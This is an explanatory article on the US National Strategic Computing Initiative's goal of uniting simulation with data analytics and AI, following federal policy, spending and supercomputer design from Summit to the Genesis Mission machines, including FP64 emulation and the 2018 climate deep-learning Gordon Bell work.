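# The National Strategic Computing Initiative's goal of uniting simulation with data analytics and AI

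## The 2015 objective and how it became federal support for AI

The National Strategic Computing Initiative (NSCI) was a United States government programme to coordinate federal work on high-performance computing (HPC), which uses thousands of linked processors to work on one problem. President Barack Obama created it on July 29, 2015, by Executive Order 13702. The order gave federal agencies five objectives, the second of which was to bring the technology for simulation closer to the technology for data analytics. Simulation uses equations that describe a system, such as the atmosphere, to compute how it behaves. Data analytics infers new information from existing data and includes machine learning, the basis of most present-day AI.

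Ten years after the order, the Department of Energy was leading a national AI programme built partly on the supercomputers it had bought for simulation. The programme's connection to Objective 2 seems weaker than one might expect, given which agency had which job and where the money went.

### Supercomputers and their arithmetic

A supercomputer consists of nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory, and a network that joins them. A node works mostly on data in its own memory. Data from other nodes has to cross the network, so the network can limit the machine's speed as much as the processors do. In many recent supercomputers, GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the arithmetic. These processors do many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but simulation and machine learning use much the same repetitive arithmetic.

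Computing speed is usually measured in flop/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10^18. "Exascale" machines reach an exaflop/s.

A flop/s figure means little without the number format. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. FP32 keeps about seven, and FP16 about three. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. Simulations usually need FP64, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. Training a neural network can use much less precise arithmetic, so the same machine can be several times faster at AI than at simulation.

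### How simulation and data analytics grew apart

A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and calculates each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The cells are spread over many nodes, so the nodes must exchange values after every step, and one slow node delays the rest. Builders of simulation machines therefore paid for fast networks, as well as for 64-bit floating-point (FP64) arithmetic. Users wrote programs in languages such as Fortran and C++ and tuned them by hand for each machine.

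Searching a billion web pages is a different job. Moving that much data is slow, so each server scans the pages on its own disks and returns a short answer, and the servers exchange little until the end. Internet companies bought large numbers of cheap servers with plenty of storage. They expected some server to be out of order at any time, so they wrote software that would have another server redo its share. *FACT SHEET* (2015), the launch handout from the president's Office of Science and Technology Policy, described these "big data" machines as a new class of HPC system that had emerged in the previous ten years.

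By 2015 this division of labour no longer fitted the work. Scientists who ran simulations had so much output that they needed large-scale analytics to make sense of it, and analysts were running into limits on scale that simulation experts knew well. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, shared features of both fields. It starts from a large collection of data, but the arithmetic is as heavy as a simulation's, and when many processors train one network they must keep combining their results. The Coalition for Networked Information's *US National Strategic Computing Initiative* described Objective 2 of the order as particularly interesting and called the disconnect between simulation and analytics increasingly evident.

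### The order and its launch documents

Objective 2 of the White House order *Creating a National Strategic Computing Initiative* (2015) is one sentence long. It directed agencies to pursue "increasing coherence between the technology base used for modeling and simulation" and the base "used for data analytic computing", but set no target, date or test of success. Objective 1, by contrast, specified a "capable exascale" system with about 100 times the performance of the 10-petaflop machines of the day, or about one exaflop/s. That gain had to hold across a range of applications the government needed.

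AI was part of the idea from the day the initiative launched, as one example among several. In the White House's launch-day post, *Advancing U.S. Leadership in High-Performance Computing*, presidential aides Tom Kalil and Jason Miller expected the combination of numerical computing and big data to allow weather simulations coupled to satellite observations. They also expected it to help analytic methods that need heavy computation, such as AI that learns new capabilities from large numbers of examples. The *FACT SHEET* gave a more concrete example, a tool trained on large collections of medical data to help radiologists find cancer in X-ray images.

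The idea predated the order. In the Office of Science and Technology Policy's December 2015 slides, *The National Strategic Computing Initiative*, officials traced the initiative to 2010 advice from the president's science council, which had wanted research on HPC systems that could efficiently analyse vast quantities of both numerical and non-numerical data. The slides also contain the closest thing to a test of success for Objective 2, which is that applications "routinely combine large-scale modeling and big data". They report that some of the about 250 people at a White House workshop that October were optimistic about convergence in the long term but thought a diversity of approaches was key in the short term.

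### Who was to do what

The order named three lead agencies. The Energy Department's Office of Science and its nuclear weapons agency would run a joint programme centred on advanced simulation and exascale computing. The Defense Department would focus on data analytic computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, would be responsible for scientific discovery, the wider HPC ecosystem and the workforce. Two other agencies would do research: the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity on alternatives to ordinary semiconductors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on measurement science. Five "deployment" agencies would provide the requirements of their missions: NASA, the FBI, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

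Although Objective 2 called for simulation and analytics to come together, the order assigned simulation mainly to the Energy Department and analytics mainly to another department. The White House explained that the assignments followed the agencies' historical roles. The Energy Department's exascale task also mentioned "analytic computing", but no single agency was responsible for combining the two technologies.

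A year later, the initiative's Executive Council, made up of officials from the White House and the participating agencies, explained Objective 2 in detail in the *National Strategic Computing Initiative Strategic Plan* (2016). The plan placed the main difficulty "within and across software layers of the HPC environment" and called for a more agile and reusable stock of software, equally capable in analytics and simulation. This was narrower than the launch handout, which had called for both hardware and software to converge. Agencies would start modestly, with "seed and pilot activities" and a search for gaps and opportunities.

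The council listed work by five agencies under Objective 2. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later asked those agencies what they had done. The table lists the plan's tasks beside examples from GAO's *High-Performance Computing* (2021).

| Agency | Task under Objective 2 in the 2016 plan | Example from GAO's 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Develop high-performance data analytics and the software around it | Large amounts of HPC time for 18 competitively selected projects |
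| NSF | Advance a data-intensive HPC ecosystem and applications at the frontiers of science | Investment in software and data systems that led to the Frontera supercomputer in Texas in 2019 |
| NASA | Increase synergy between simulation and analytics in Earth and space science and aeronautics | A cloud service that makes large-scale computing easier for its users to reach |
| NIH | Develop methods, algorithms and lasting software for biomedical research | 418 grants or grant supplements for research software |
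| NOAA | Use big data as input to its predictions and as output for its customers | More than 130 datasets moved to industry partners' cloud systems |

None of the five examples mentions AI, and some are only loosely connected to coherence. It is hard to see, for instance, how putting historical lightning records on a commercial cloud brings simulation and analytics together. NSF, at least, had claimed the goal early, listing increasing coherence among its planned activities in a statement on the launch (NSF, 2015).

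### Did Objective 2 lead to the later AI work?

The plan's section on Objective 2 lists no Energy Department programme, although the department owned the machines on which much of the later federal AI work ran. Those machines appear under Objective 1, where the council described the department's purchase of the "CORAL" systems, named after the laboratories at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore, as a step towards exascale. Summit, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that became important for deep learning, was one of these systems.

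The plan's clearest example of deep learning is also under Objective 1. In a three-year pilot project, the Energy Department's laboratories and NIH's National Cancer Institute would use CORAL-class machines for cancer research. They would look for new computational ways to attack the mutant proteins behind some aggressive cancers, explore deep learning as a way to combine and extract features from data for large-scale drug screening, and study how existing therapies perform in real-world settings. The council wrote that the project joined data and science in new ways and might influence the architecture of exascale machines, which is very nearly what Objective 2 asked for.

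GAO's audit follows the same pattern, with AI appearing under several objectives but not in the examples for Objective 2. It lists the cancer partnership's open-source deep learning software under the objective on the HPC ecosystem, and the partnership itself under public-private collaboration. The examples for future computing technologies include an NSF programme that applied machine learning to the effects of urbanisation and natural disasters.

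The timing also counts against a strong causal claim. The Energy Department had announced the contract for Summit in November 2014, eight months before the order. The council said agencies would carry out the strategy in fiscal year 2016 through HPC activities they had already planned.

Objective 2 may still have had some influence. The plan's chapter on agency roles gave all three lead agencies, including the Energy Department, a role in increasing "technology coherence", and the council described its benefits as common to all three. A project's place in a planning document may reflect who was paying for it more than why anyone wanted it. Officials who had read Objective 2 could well have been more receptive to a deep learning proposal for an exascale machine. Such influence is hard to trace, but a procurement document in which the department cited Objective 2 to justify a design choice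 would be better evidence than anything in the plan or the audit. Based on these documents, the objective looks more like an accurate description of where computing was going than a cause of the move.

### What the agencies spent

Federal budget figures are easy to confuse. The president requests money, Congress decides how much to appropriate, and agencies then obligate that money by signing contracts or awarding grants. An announced total may combine several years and sources.

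For fiscal year 2017 the president requested $285 million for the Energy Department's part of the NSCI and $33 million for NSF's, covering the initiative as a whole. GAO later found that the Energy Department had obligated about $2.2 billion for exascale computing in fiscal years 2016 through 2020. Over the same period, NSF cited $461 million in support of the exascale objective, and the Defense Department about $169 million. Congress also appropriated about $897 million from 2017 through 2020 for the facilities that would house three exascale machines, mostly for Aurora at Argonne and Frontier at Oak Ridge.

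The examples for Objective 2 include no dollar figures. Officials told GAO that, apart from the exascale effort and a general increase for NSF, agencies had received no additional funding to carry out the plan. The agencies mostly counted existing programmes that fitted its objectives. All ten agencies reported steps on all 71 of the plan's efforts and described 69 as ongoing. That result is hard to interpret because an effort with no end point can stay ongoing indefinitely.

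Oversight was also limited. The order required annual progress reports for five years, but White House science officials knew of none that the Executive Council had prepared. A joint office that had tracked progress in monthly meetings stopped convening regularly after January 2017, about eighteen months after the order.

### How coherence lost its separate place

In June 2019 the government asked the public whether the five objectives needed revision and which areas of the 2016 plan no longer deserved priority. The notice, the Federal Register's *Request for Information on Update to Strategic Computing Objectives* (2019), cited progress towards exascale, the growing role of computing near the source of the data ("edge" computing), and new hardware for specific tasks. The committee in charge was to consult the government's Select Committee on AI, a sign that AI now had its own policy structure.

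The revision came out in November 2019 and reduced the objectives from five to three. NITRD, the federal networking and computing research programme, lists the three in its website summary, *National Strategic Computing Initiative Update* (2019), as pioneering new forms of digital and non-digital computation, developing the national computing infrastructure and ecosystem, and expanding partnerships. Coherence between simulation and analytics was no longer an objective. Nor was exascale, but the exascale programme had the contracts and budget to continue. Nextgov's *White House Updates National Strategic Computing Initiative* described the new version as placing much sharper emphasis on hardware, software, infrastructure and real-world applications.

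A year later, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, published a full strategy, *Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2020). Its four objectives cover computing as a national asset, software and data, research and development, and the workforce. The document discusses AI throughout, and one passage lists a "data and AI tsunami" among the trends that required an urgent response. The phrase "technology coherence" appears in only one sentence, on agency roles, which repeats the 2016 wording almost exactly.

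This plan reflects Objective 2 more in substance than in name. Under research and development, agencies were to expand platforms that integrate machine learning into simulation, and to support hybrid methods that combine physics-based simulation with deep learning modules to make more accurate predictions. The plan also gave a fuller account of the method behind the joint cancer work. Changes in the RAS family of proteins drive more than 30 percent of cancers. To find treatments, researchers would need adaptive machine learning that could help drive physical simulations at several scales, giving a more realistic view of the biology. In 2016 officials had hoped for a shared body of software, and by 2020 they could describe specific ways to combine simulation with machine learning.

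GAO found that the 2020 plan did not address what the strategy would cost or which resources it needed. The plan also lacked performance measures and a comparison with the separate American AI Initiative. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021* (2024) reported progress on the plan in June 2024, with AI as a separate sub-objective under research and development.

### The Energy Department's own AI plans and the Genesis Mission

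Meanwhile the Energy Department was making AI plans that did not depend on the NSCI. By March 2019 its computing research programme included AI and machine learning projects, according to the minutes of its advisory committee, ASCAC (2019). That year the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories held a series of town hall meetings on AI, and their report, *AI for Science*, appeared in 2020. A second round of laboratory workshops led to a 2023 report that extended the agenda to energy and national security. One of its themes was the surrogate model, a neural network trained on the results of a simulation to approximate them much faster.

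In July 2024 the department proposed a larger programme, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise $2.4 billion a year for it over five years. The bill would have permitted the spending but not provided the money, and Congress did not pass it.

The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, has many of the same aims. The order directed the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" from the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud systems, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. It also required a list of at least 20 scientific and technological challenges within 60 days and a working demonstration on at least one of them within 270 days. The Department of Energy says it aims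 to double the productivity and impact of American research and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission (National Academies, *Information Technology*).

The computers on this platform must support both simulation and the training of large AI models. Objective 2 had the same aim, but in 2015 officials presented learning from examples as one thing that better-integrated supercomputers might allow. In 2025 AI was the purpose, and simulation was one of the resources it could use.

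The order appropriated no money, since only Congress can do that. A budget law of July 2025 had already provided $150 million for the department to prepare scientific data and develop AI models. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments for Genesis. That total may include money Congress had already provided, so adding the two figures could count some money twice. The department has since selected nearly 300 projects.

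Critics are concerned that Genesis diverts funds from other research. Checking this requires comparing Congress's appropriations for the rest of the department's science before and after Genesis began, and finding what share of existing programmes' money now goes to AI projects. The announced total and the number of projects are not enough, because a department can pay for a new programme with new appropriations or by moving money within its existing budget.

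## How supercomputers came to be designed for both simulation and AI

The Energy Department ordered the Summit supercomputer in 2014 for simulations. When Oak Ridge opened it in June 2018, it was also one of the world's fastest machines for training neural networks. The department didn't include AI in its requirements until its next purchase. Since then, GPU makers have shifted so far towards AI that users now disagree about how much the shift harms simulation.

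### What each kind of work needs

| Part of the machine | Simulation | Neural-network training |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Usually FP64 | FP32, FP16 or shorter |
| Memory | Fast access to large grids, with little arithmetic on each number | Room for the model and its intermediate results, with much arithmetic on each number |
| Network | Frequent small messages between neighbouring nodes | A very large exchange among all nodes at every step |
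| File storage | Occasional writing of very large files | Constant reading of many small examples in random order |
| Software | Fortran and C++ programs that use the Message Passing Interface (MPI) | Python frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow |

Simulation and AI training have the most in common in their demands on the network. In *Integrating Deep Learning in Domain Sciences at Exascale*, Archibald, Chow and colleagues describe the usual way to train on many nodes. Every node holds a copy of the model and uses its own training examples to compute a gradient, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The nodes then add up their gradients and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. For a model with 100 million parameters in FP32, the gradient is 400 megabytes. An efficient all-reduce requires each node to send about twice that, which takes at least 32 milliseconds per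 step over a 25-gigabyte-per-second connection. Nodes that finish early also have to wait for the slowest one, as in a weather simulation. A laboratory that had bought a fast network for simulations therefore already had much of what training required.

File storage and software were less suited to AI. Some HPC file systems supplied data too slowly for training, and one of PyTorch's communication libraries could not use the fast networks efficiently. Archibald and colleagues attributed the software problem to companies writing the frameworks mainly for their own cloud systems. Their answer was MagmaDNN, a deep learning framework built on MPI and the mathematical libraries that simulation programs already used.

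### Summit and its Tensor Cores

Summit had 4,608 nodes, each with two IBM Power9 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and six Nvidia V100 GPUs. Inside a node, fast links joined each CPU to three GPUs and those GPUs to one another, at up to 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. The node's connection to the rest of the machine ran at half that speed. During AI training, the GPUs in a node could first combine their gradients over the fast links and then send a single result across the network.

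Each node also had 1.6 terabytes of solid-state storage, mainly so that simulations could save their state quickly and restart after a fault. Training programs could also copy their examples there at the start and then read them locally, which reduced the load on the shared file system.

Most of Summit's speed at AI came from the V100's Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply and add small matrices. In one clock cycle, a Tensor Core computes D = A × B + C for 4×4 matrices. Each of the 16 numbers in D needs four multiplications and four additions, which makes 128 operations. A V100 has 640 Tensor Cores, so it can do 81,920 of these operations per cycle. Its 2,560 ordinary FP64 units can each do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, for a total of 5,120 operations, one-sixteenth as many. Together, Summit's 27,648 GPUs can do about 200 petaflop/s in FP64 and more than 3 exaflop/s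 in FP16.

A chip can fit so much low-precision arithmetic because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits and an FP64 number has 53, so an FP64 multiplier needs about 23 times the area. Matrix multiplication also reuses its inputs, and a Tensor Core uses each number it reads in four multiplications. To limit rounding errors, the circuit multiplies in FP16 but can add the results in FP32. The 3-exaflop/s figure is the upper limit for programs that do almost nothing but multiply matrices. Training comes much closer to that than most simulations do.

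AI does not seem to have been a requirement when the laboratories ordered the machine. In their January 2014 tender, they asked vendors to predict performance on benchmark programs. Most were simulation codes, a few tested data-heavy work such as sorting and searching graphs, and none trained a neural network. The contract announced that November specified Nvidia's future Volta generation of GPUs, but Nvidia did not present the Tensor Core until May 2017. The laboratories may have learned of it earlier in confidence and welcomed it. Even so, the Tensor Core came with the Volta GPUs that Nvidia delivered, and the company had its own commercial reasons to build it.

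### AI in tenders and benchmarks

That changed with CORAL-2, the April 2018 tender that led to Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore. Alongside simulations of galaxies, molecules and fluids, its benchmarks included a data analytics suite and a deep learning suite. The deep learning suite covered image recognition, networks for sequential data, and models from the department's joint cancer project. Vendors had to commit to a speed on such benchmarks, so a design that was good only at simulation was now a commercial risk. This was a firmer demand for coherence than anything in the 2016 strategic plan, whether or not Objective 2 was the reason for it.

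Supercomputer benchmarks changed too. The TOP500 list ranks machines by High-Performance Linpack (HPL), which times the solution of a very large system of linear equations in FP64. In 2019 researchers introduced a variant, now called HPL-MxP, that allows lower-precision formats as long as the final answer is as accurate as before. The program splits the matrix into two triangular factors in low precision and uses them to find a rough solution. It then computes in FP64 how far that solution is from satisfying the equations, uses the same factors to find a correction, and repeats until the error is small enough. For n equations, the factorisation takes on the order of n³ operations and each correction only n², so nearly all the work is done in the faster low-precision arithmetic.

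In November 2025, El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP and 1.8 on HPL. Argonne's Aurora scored 11.6 and 1.0, and Frontier scored 11.4 and 1.4. Low precision made these machines roughly eight to twelve times as fast at the same task. However, the benchmark's matrix is chosen so that the corrections converge quickly, and they converge less readily for many matrices from real simulations.

HPL-MxP involves no training and reads almost no data from storage. MLPerf HPC, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, more closely resembles scientific AI work. It measures how long a machine takes to train a given neural network to a set quality. Its tasks include estimating the properties of simulated universes, finding storms in climate data and predicting the structures of proteins. In the November 2023 results, Nvidia completed the protein task, a shortened version of the full training,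 in about 7.5 minutes on 2,080 of its H100 GPUs. Slow storage or a slow network lengthens the training time, so the benchmark tests more of the machine than HPL-MxP does. But it has no single ranking, and far fewer laboratories have taken part.

### The newer machines

Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan all combine exascale FP64 performance with fast low-precision arithmetic. Some later machines are designed much more for AI. The table gives the announced schedule for those not yet confirmed as running.

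| Machine | Laboratory | GPUs | Status or schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Running in November 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery planned for 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Delivery planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced in October 2025 |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Rubin | Planned for late 2026 |
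| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Rubin | In planning in July 2026 |

Lux is the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, as Amir (2026) reported on November 20 in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Oak Ridge and AMD had planned it for early 2026, and it entered the TOP500 at number 14. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux as one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The other is Discovery, Frontier's successor. Scientists are already preparing for Discovery, and UDaily's *UD team tapped to push next-gen supercomputer to its limits* (2026) announced in July that a University of Delaware group would help.

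Solstice would be the largest AI machine in the Department of Energy's laboratories, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in both Argonne systems. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build Mission and Vision at Los Alamos, according to the department's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

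HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reported up to 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" for Solstice and Equinox together. This is over a thousand times El Capitan's HPL score, but the two figures are not comparable. HPL measures FP64 arithmetic on a real problem. The AI figure works out to 20 petaflop/s for each of the 110,000 GPUs, a rate that a Blackwell GPU reaches only by using 4-bit numbers and skipping calculations in which an input is zero.

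### What simulation loses when GPUs give less room to FP64

Satoshi Matsuoka, director of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science, one of Japan's main supercomputing centres, collected performance figures for Nvidia chips in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). The B200 offers about 40 teraflop/s in the 64-bit format FP64, while the B300, a later chip in the same Blackwell family, offers about 1.2. In the 8-bit format FP8, the B300 can do 5,000 teraflop/s, some 4,000 times its FP64 rate. The next generation, Rubin, returns to about 33 teraflop/s in FP64.

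The announcements for Solstice and Equinox specified only "Blackwell" GPUs. With B200s, the two machines together would have about 4.4 exaflop/s of FP64. With B300s, they would have about 130 petaflop/s, less than Summit had in 2018. AMD made the same trade to a lesser degree in the MI355X, the chip in Lux. Its peak rate for FP64 matrix arithmetic is about 79 teraflop/s, roughly half that of the earlier MI300X.

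A lower peak FP64 rate does not slow many simulations, because they already leave most of the arithmetic units idle while waiting for data from memory. El Capitan, for example, reaches 1.8 exaflop/s on HPL but only about 17 petaflop/s on HPCG, a benchmark built to resemble such programs. These simulations slow down only when the FP64 units can no longer process data as fast as memory supplies it.

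Matsuoka gives the example of a grid calculation that updates each cell from its own value and those of its six neighbours, doing about half an operation for every byte it reads. The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes per second, enough for 4 teraflop/s, but the FP64 units can do only 1.3, so the program runs at about a third of the speed that the memory would allow. On Rubin the same calculation could use 11 teraflop/s, and the chip can do 33. The B300 is therefore a serious step back for this common type of simulation, but Rubin is not. Programs that multiply large FP64 matrices, as many in materials science and quantum chemistry do, lose performance on both chips unless they can move that work to the low-precision circuits.

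One way to do so is a mixed-precision solver of the kind HPL-MxP measures. Azzam Haidar and colleagues found in 2018 that such a solver could be up to four times as fast on a V100 as one that used FP64 throughout. The method suits only problems that a program can state as a system of equations and whose solution it can then correct step by step. When small changes in the input cause large changes in the answer, the corrections may converge slowly or not at all.

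### Building FP64 results from short numbers

The Ozaki scheme is more general, because it reproduces FP64 matrix multiplication itself. Its original form cuts each long number into short slices. For example, a device that can multiply only two-digit numbers can compute 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting the factors into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products, 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652, add up to exactly 7,006,652 once each is shifted to its proper place. A GPU does the same with 8-bit slices of whole matrices. An FP64 number needs seven or eight slices, and the number of small products grows with the square of the number of slices.

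A newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders. To multiply 12 by 13, it is enough to divide both by 5, 7 and 9 and multiply the remainders. The products leave remainders of 1, 2 and 3, and the only number below 315 (5 × 7 × 9) with those remainders is 156. The number of multiplications rises in proportion to the number of divisors, rather than with a square as in the earlier version. *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) analyses an FP8 version in which 12 divisors are enough for FP64 accuracy and each FP64 matrix multiplication takes 37 low-precision ones. Dividing Rubin's 17.5 petaflop/s in FP8 by 37 gives a ceiling of 473 teraflop/s. Converting the inputs into remainders also takes time, and for large square matrices the model predicts about 235 teraflop/s. Nvidia's specification is about 200, six times the chip's native FP64 rate. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) had already shown that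 FP8 circuits could perform FP64 matrix multiplication.

Both versions have trouble when a matrix mixes very large and very small numbers. The scheme converts FP64 values into integers that share a scale, so small values need extra bits to keep their digits. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, by Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, all at Nvidia (2025), describes a way to estimate, before the multiplication starts, how many extra bits are needed. For each row and column to be multiplied, the software adds the largest exponent (power of two) in each and subtracts the largest exponent among the actual products. If the row is (2²⁰, 1) and the column is (1, 2²⁰), the result is 20 + 20 − 20 = 20, so the software sets aside 20 extra bits and one more for safety. If the estimate is too high for emulation to be worthwhile, or the input contains infinities or invalid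 values, the software switches to the native FP64 units.

With these safeguards, the Nvidia team measured matrix multiplication at up to 2.3 times native speed on the GB200, a data-centre product with B200-class GPUs, and up to 13.2 times on the RTX Pro 6000, a card with very little native FP64. The checks took less than 10 percent of the running time. On inputs designed to expose lost digits, emulation with a fixed number of bits failed, but the version that could switch to native FP64 passed. Larger calculations gain less because matrix multiplication is only part of the work. On the RTX card, a standard matrix factorisation ran up to 3.7 times as fast, and Nvidia reports that Quantum Espresso, a widely used materials program, ran 1.5 times as fast.

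These results make a good case for emulation in dense matrix work. But they also depend on native FP64 hardware, even though emulation is supposed to make the decline of that hardware harmless. On a chip like the B300, switching to native FP64 preserves accuracy, but the calculation then runs at 1.2 teraflop/s.

AMD, which sells GPUs with more native FP64, disputes how many HPC workloads emulation can help. Nicholas Malaya of AMD estimated that 60 to 70 percent would gain little from it, according to Dataconomy. He also warned of errors in material science and combustion codes, where the equations are more sensitive, and estimated that emulation roughly doubles memory use. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the company was saying emulation suited less than 10 percent of workloads and tripled memory use. Neither percentage is easy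 to check, because a share of "workloads" can mean programs, users or computing time. Dan Ernst of Nvidia rejects the claim that the results are second-rate. "It's still FP64," he said in TechBriefly (2026), only constructed differently in hardware.

Published tests favour Nvidia on accuracy, at least for matrix multiplication with the safeguards on. AMD has the better argument on coverage, supported partly by the work of Matsuoka, a strong advocate of emulation. In his model, some calculations with sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros, go back to the native units because converting the numbers takes more time than the fast circuits save. The model also shows a weakness in the three-dimensional Fourier transform, which many turbulence and materials codes use. An emulated transform of a grid with 1,024 points per side would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300, compared with 13 if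 memory speed were the only limit. That is still faster than the chip's native FP64. These are projections, and Matsuoka has yet to publish the measurements that would test them.

The Energy Department is buying both kinds of chip. The Doudna, Mission and Vision supercomputers will use Rubin chips. Matsuoka notes that the Genesis Mission has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for FP64-accurate science on AI-centred hardware. According to Peddie (2026), in *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI*, the department chose the MI430X for the Discovery supercomputer, and the chip combines native FP64 with 432 gigabytes of memory.

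## Deep learning on Summit and the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize

In 2018 a team from Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and Nvidia used nearly all of Summit to train a neural network on the output of a climate simulation. The program ran at about one exaflop/s, and the team shared that year's Gordon Bell Prize. The work came close to what Objective 2 described, since it applied machine learning to simulation data on a machine bought for simulation. The speed is well documented, but there is much less evidence about how well a network learns when it trains on that many GPUs.

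### The prize and the task

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, founded the Gordon Bell Prize in 1987. The prize tracks the progress of parallel computing and, according to Berkeley Lab, rewards innovation in applying HPC to science, engineering and large-scale data analytics. The climate team entered for peak performance and time to solution, so its paper is mostly about speed.

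In *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, Kurth, Luehr and colleagues (2018) wanted to find tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that bring California more than half its rain. A climate simulation produces values for wind, pressure and moisture at every point but does not mark where a storm begins and ends. Climate scientists had mostly reported coarse statistics, such as the number of storms worldwide. With an outline of each storm, they could also calculate how much rain fell inside it.

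The data consisted of about 63,000 snapshots of simulated climate, each a grid of 1,152 by 768 points with 16 variables, including temperature, wind and water vapour. The network had to label every point as cyclone, atmospheric river or background. The team used 80 percent of the snapshots for training and the rest for validation and testing.

The labels came from older rule-based programs because nobody had drawn the correct outlines by hand. To find atmospheric rivers, a program estimated how much water vapour the wind was carrying, kept the top 5 percent of values, and looked for long, narrow regions among them. For cyclones, it used thresholds for pressure, temperature and rotation to find the centre, then thresholds for moisture, wind and rain to find the extent. *ExtremeWeather* (2016), which introduced an earlier dataset for the same problem, noted that such rules do worse than human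 experts.

The team adapted two image-recognition networks, Tiramisu, with 7.8 million parameters, and DeepLabv3+, with 43.7 million. Training DeepLabv3+ on one image takes about 14.4 trillion operations. It used the GPUs more efficiently than Tiramisu and produced the record speed.

### Getting the images to the GPUs

A single GPU training Tiramisu could use 189 megabytes of images per second. At that rate the full machine would need 5.23 terabytes per second, more than twice the target speed of Summit's shared file system. The solid-state drives inside the nodes were fast enough, but none could hold the whole dataset. The team therefore gave each node its own random selection of 1,500 images, or 250 per GPU. A batch drawn from thousands of such selections is statistically very similar to one drawn from the full set, and 250 images per GPU were enough for training to converge.

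In the first version, every node copied its own images from the shared file system. On 1,024 nodes this took 10 to 20 minutes, because an average of 23 nodes read each file, and it made the file system almost unusable for everyone else. In the improved version, one node read each file and sent copies to the others that needed it over Summit's much faster network. This took less than three minutes for 1,024 nodes and less than seven for 4,500.

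The paper gives the dataset's size as 3.5 terabytes, but the team's December 2018 slides, *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics* (Kurth, Treichler and colleagues, 2018), give 20 terabytes for the same 63,000 samples. The smaller figure is consistent with the size of each sample. A snapshot of 1,152 × 768 × 16 numbers at four bytes each takes up 57 megabytes, so 63,000 of them take up about 3.6 terabytes. The slides also put 250 samples at about 15 gigabytes, which implies 3.8 terabytes in total. Perhaps the 20 terabytes included simulation output that the training did not use.

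### Combining the gradients

Data parallelism puts a copy of the network on every GPU, so each training step needed an all-reduce of the gradients. The team used Horovod, an add-on from Uber that spreads training in Google's TensorFlow framework over many processors. Horovod worked well up to about 1,024 GPUs, but beyond that efficiency fell dramatically.

The control messages were part of the trouble. The gradient comes in pieces from different layers, and the program ran more than a hundred all-reduces per step to combine them across GPUs. TensorFlow can finish these pieces in a different order on each GPU. If one GPU is waiting to combine piece 5 while another is waiting to combine piece 8, neither can continue. Horovod avoids this by having every process report which pieces are ready to a central coordinator, which sends back an order for all to follow. With 27,360 processes, the coordinator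 would receive more than 2.7 million messages per step.

Kurth and colleagues arranged the processes in a tree. Each process waits until the processes directly below it are ready, then sends one message to the process above. The coordinator's instructions travel down the same way. If each process has r others directly below it, no process sends or receives more than r + 1 messages per piece, no matter how large the machine is. The coordinator's load fell from millions of messages per second to thousands. Values of r from 2 to 8 worked equally well.

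The all-reduce itself was also too slow. Nvidia's communication library passes data around a ring of GPUs. This makes good use of the fast links inside a node, but the delays add up when the ring has thousands of members. MPI, the standard library for simulations, often uses tree-shaped patterns that cope better with large numbers of nodes. The team combined the two:

1. Nvidia's library added up the gradients of the six GPUs in each node.
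2. Four of the six GPUs each took a quarter of the result and used MPI to add it to the matching quarter from every other node.
3. Nvidia's library copied the four finished quarters to all six GPUs.

Four was the best number in the team's tests, probably because each node's network hardware appeared to the software as four devices.

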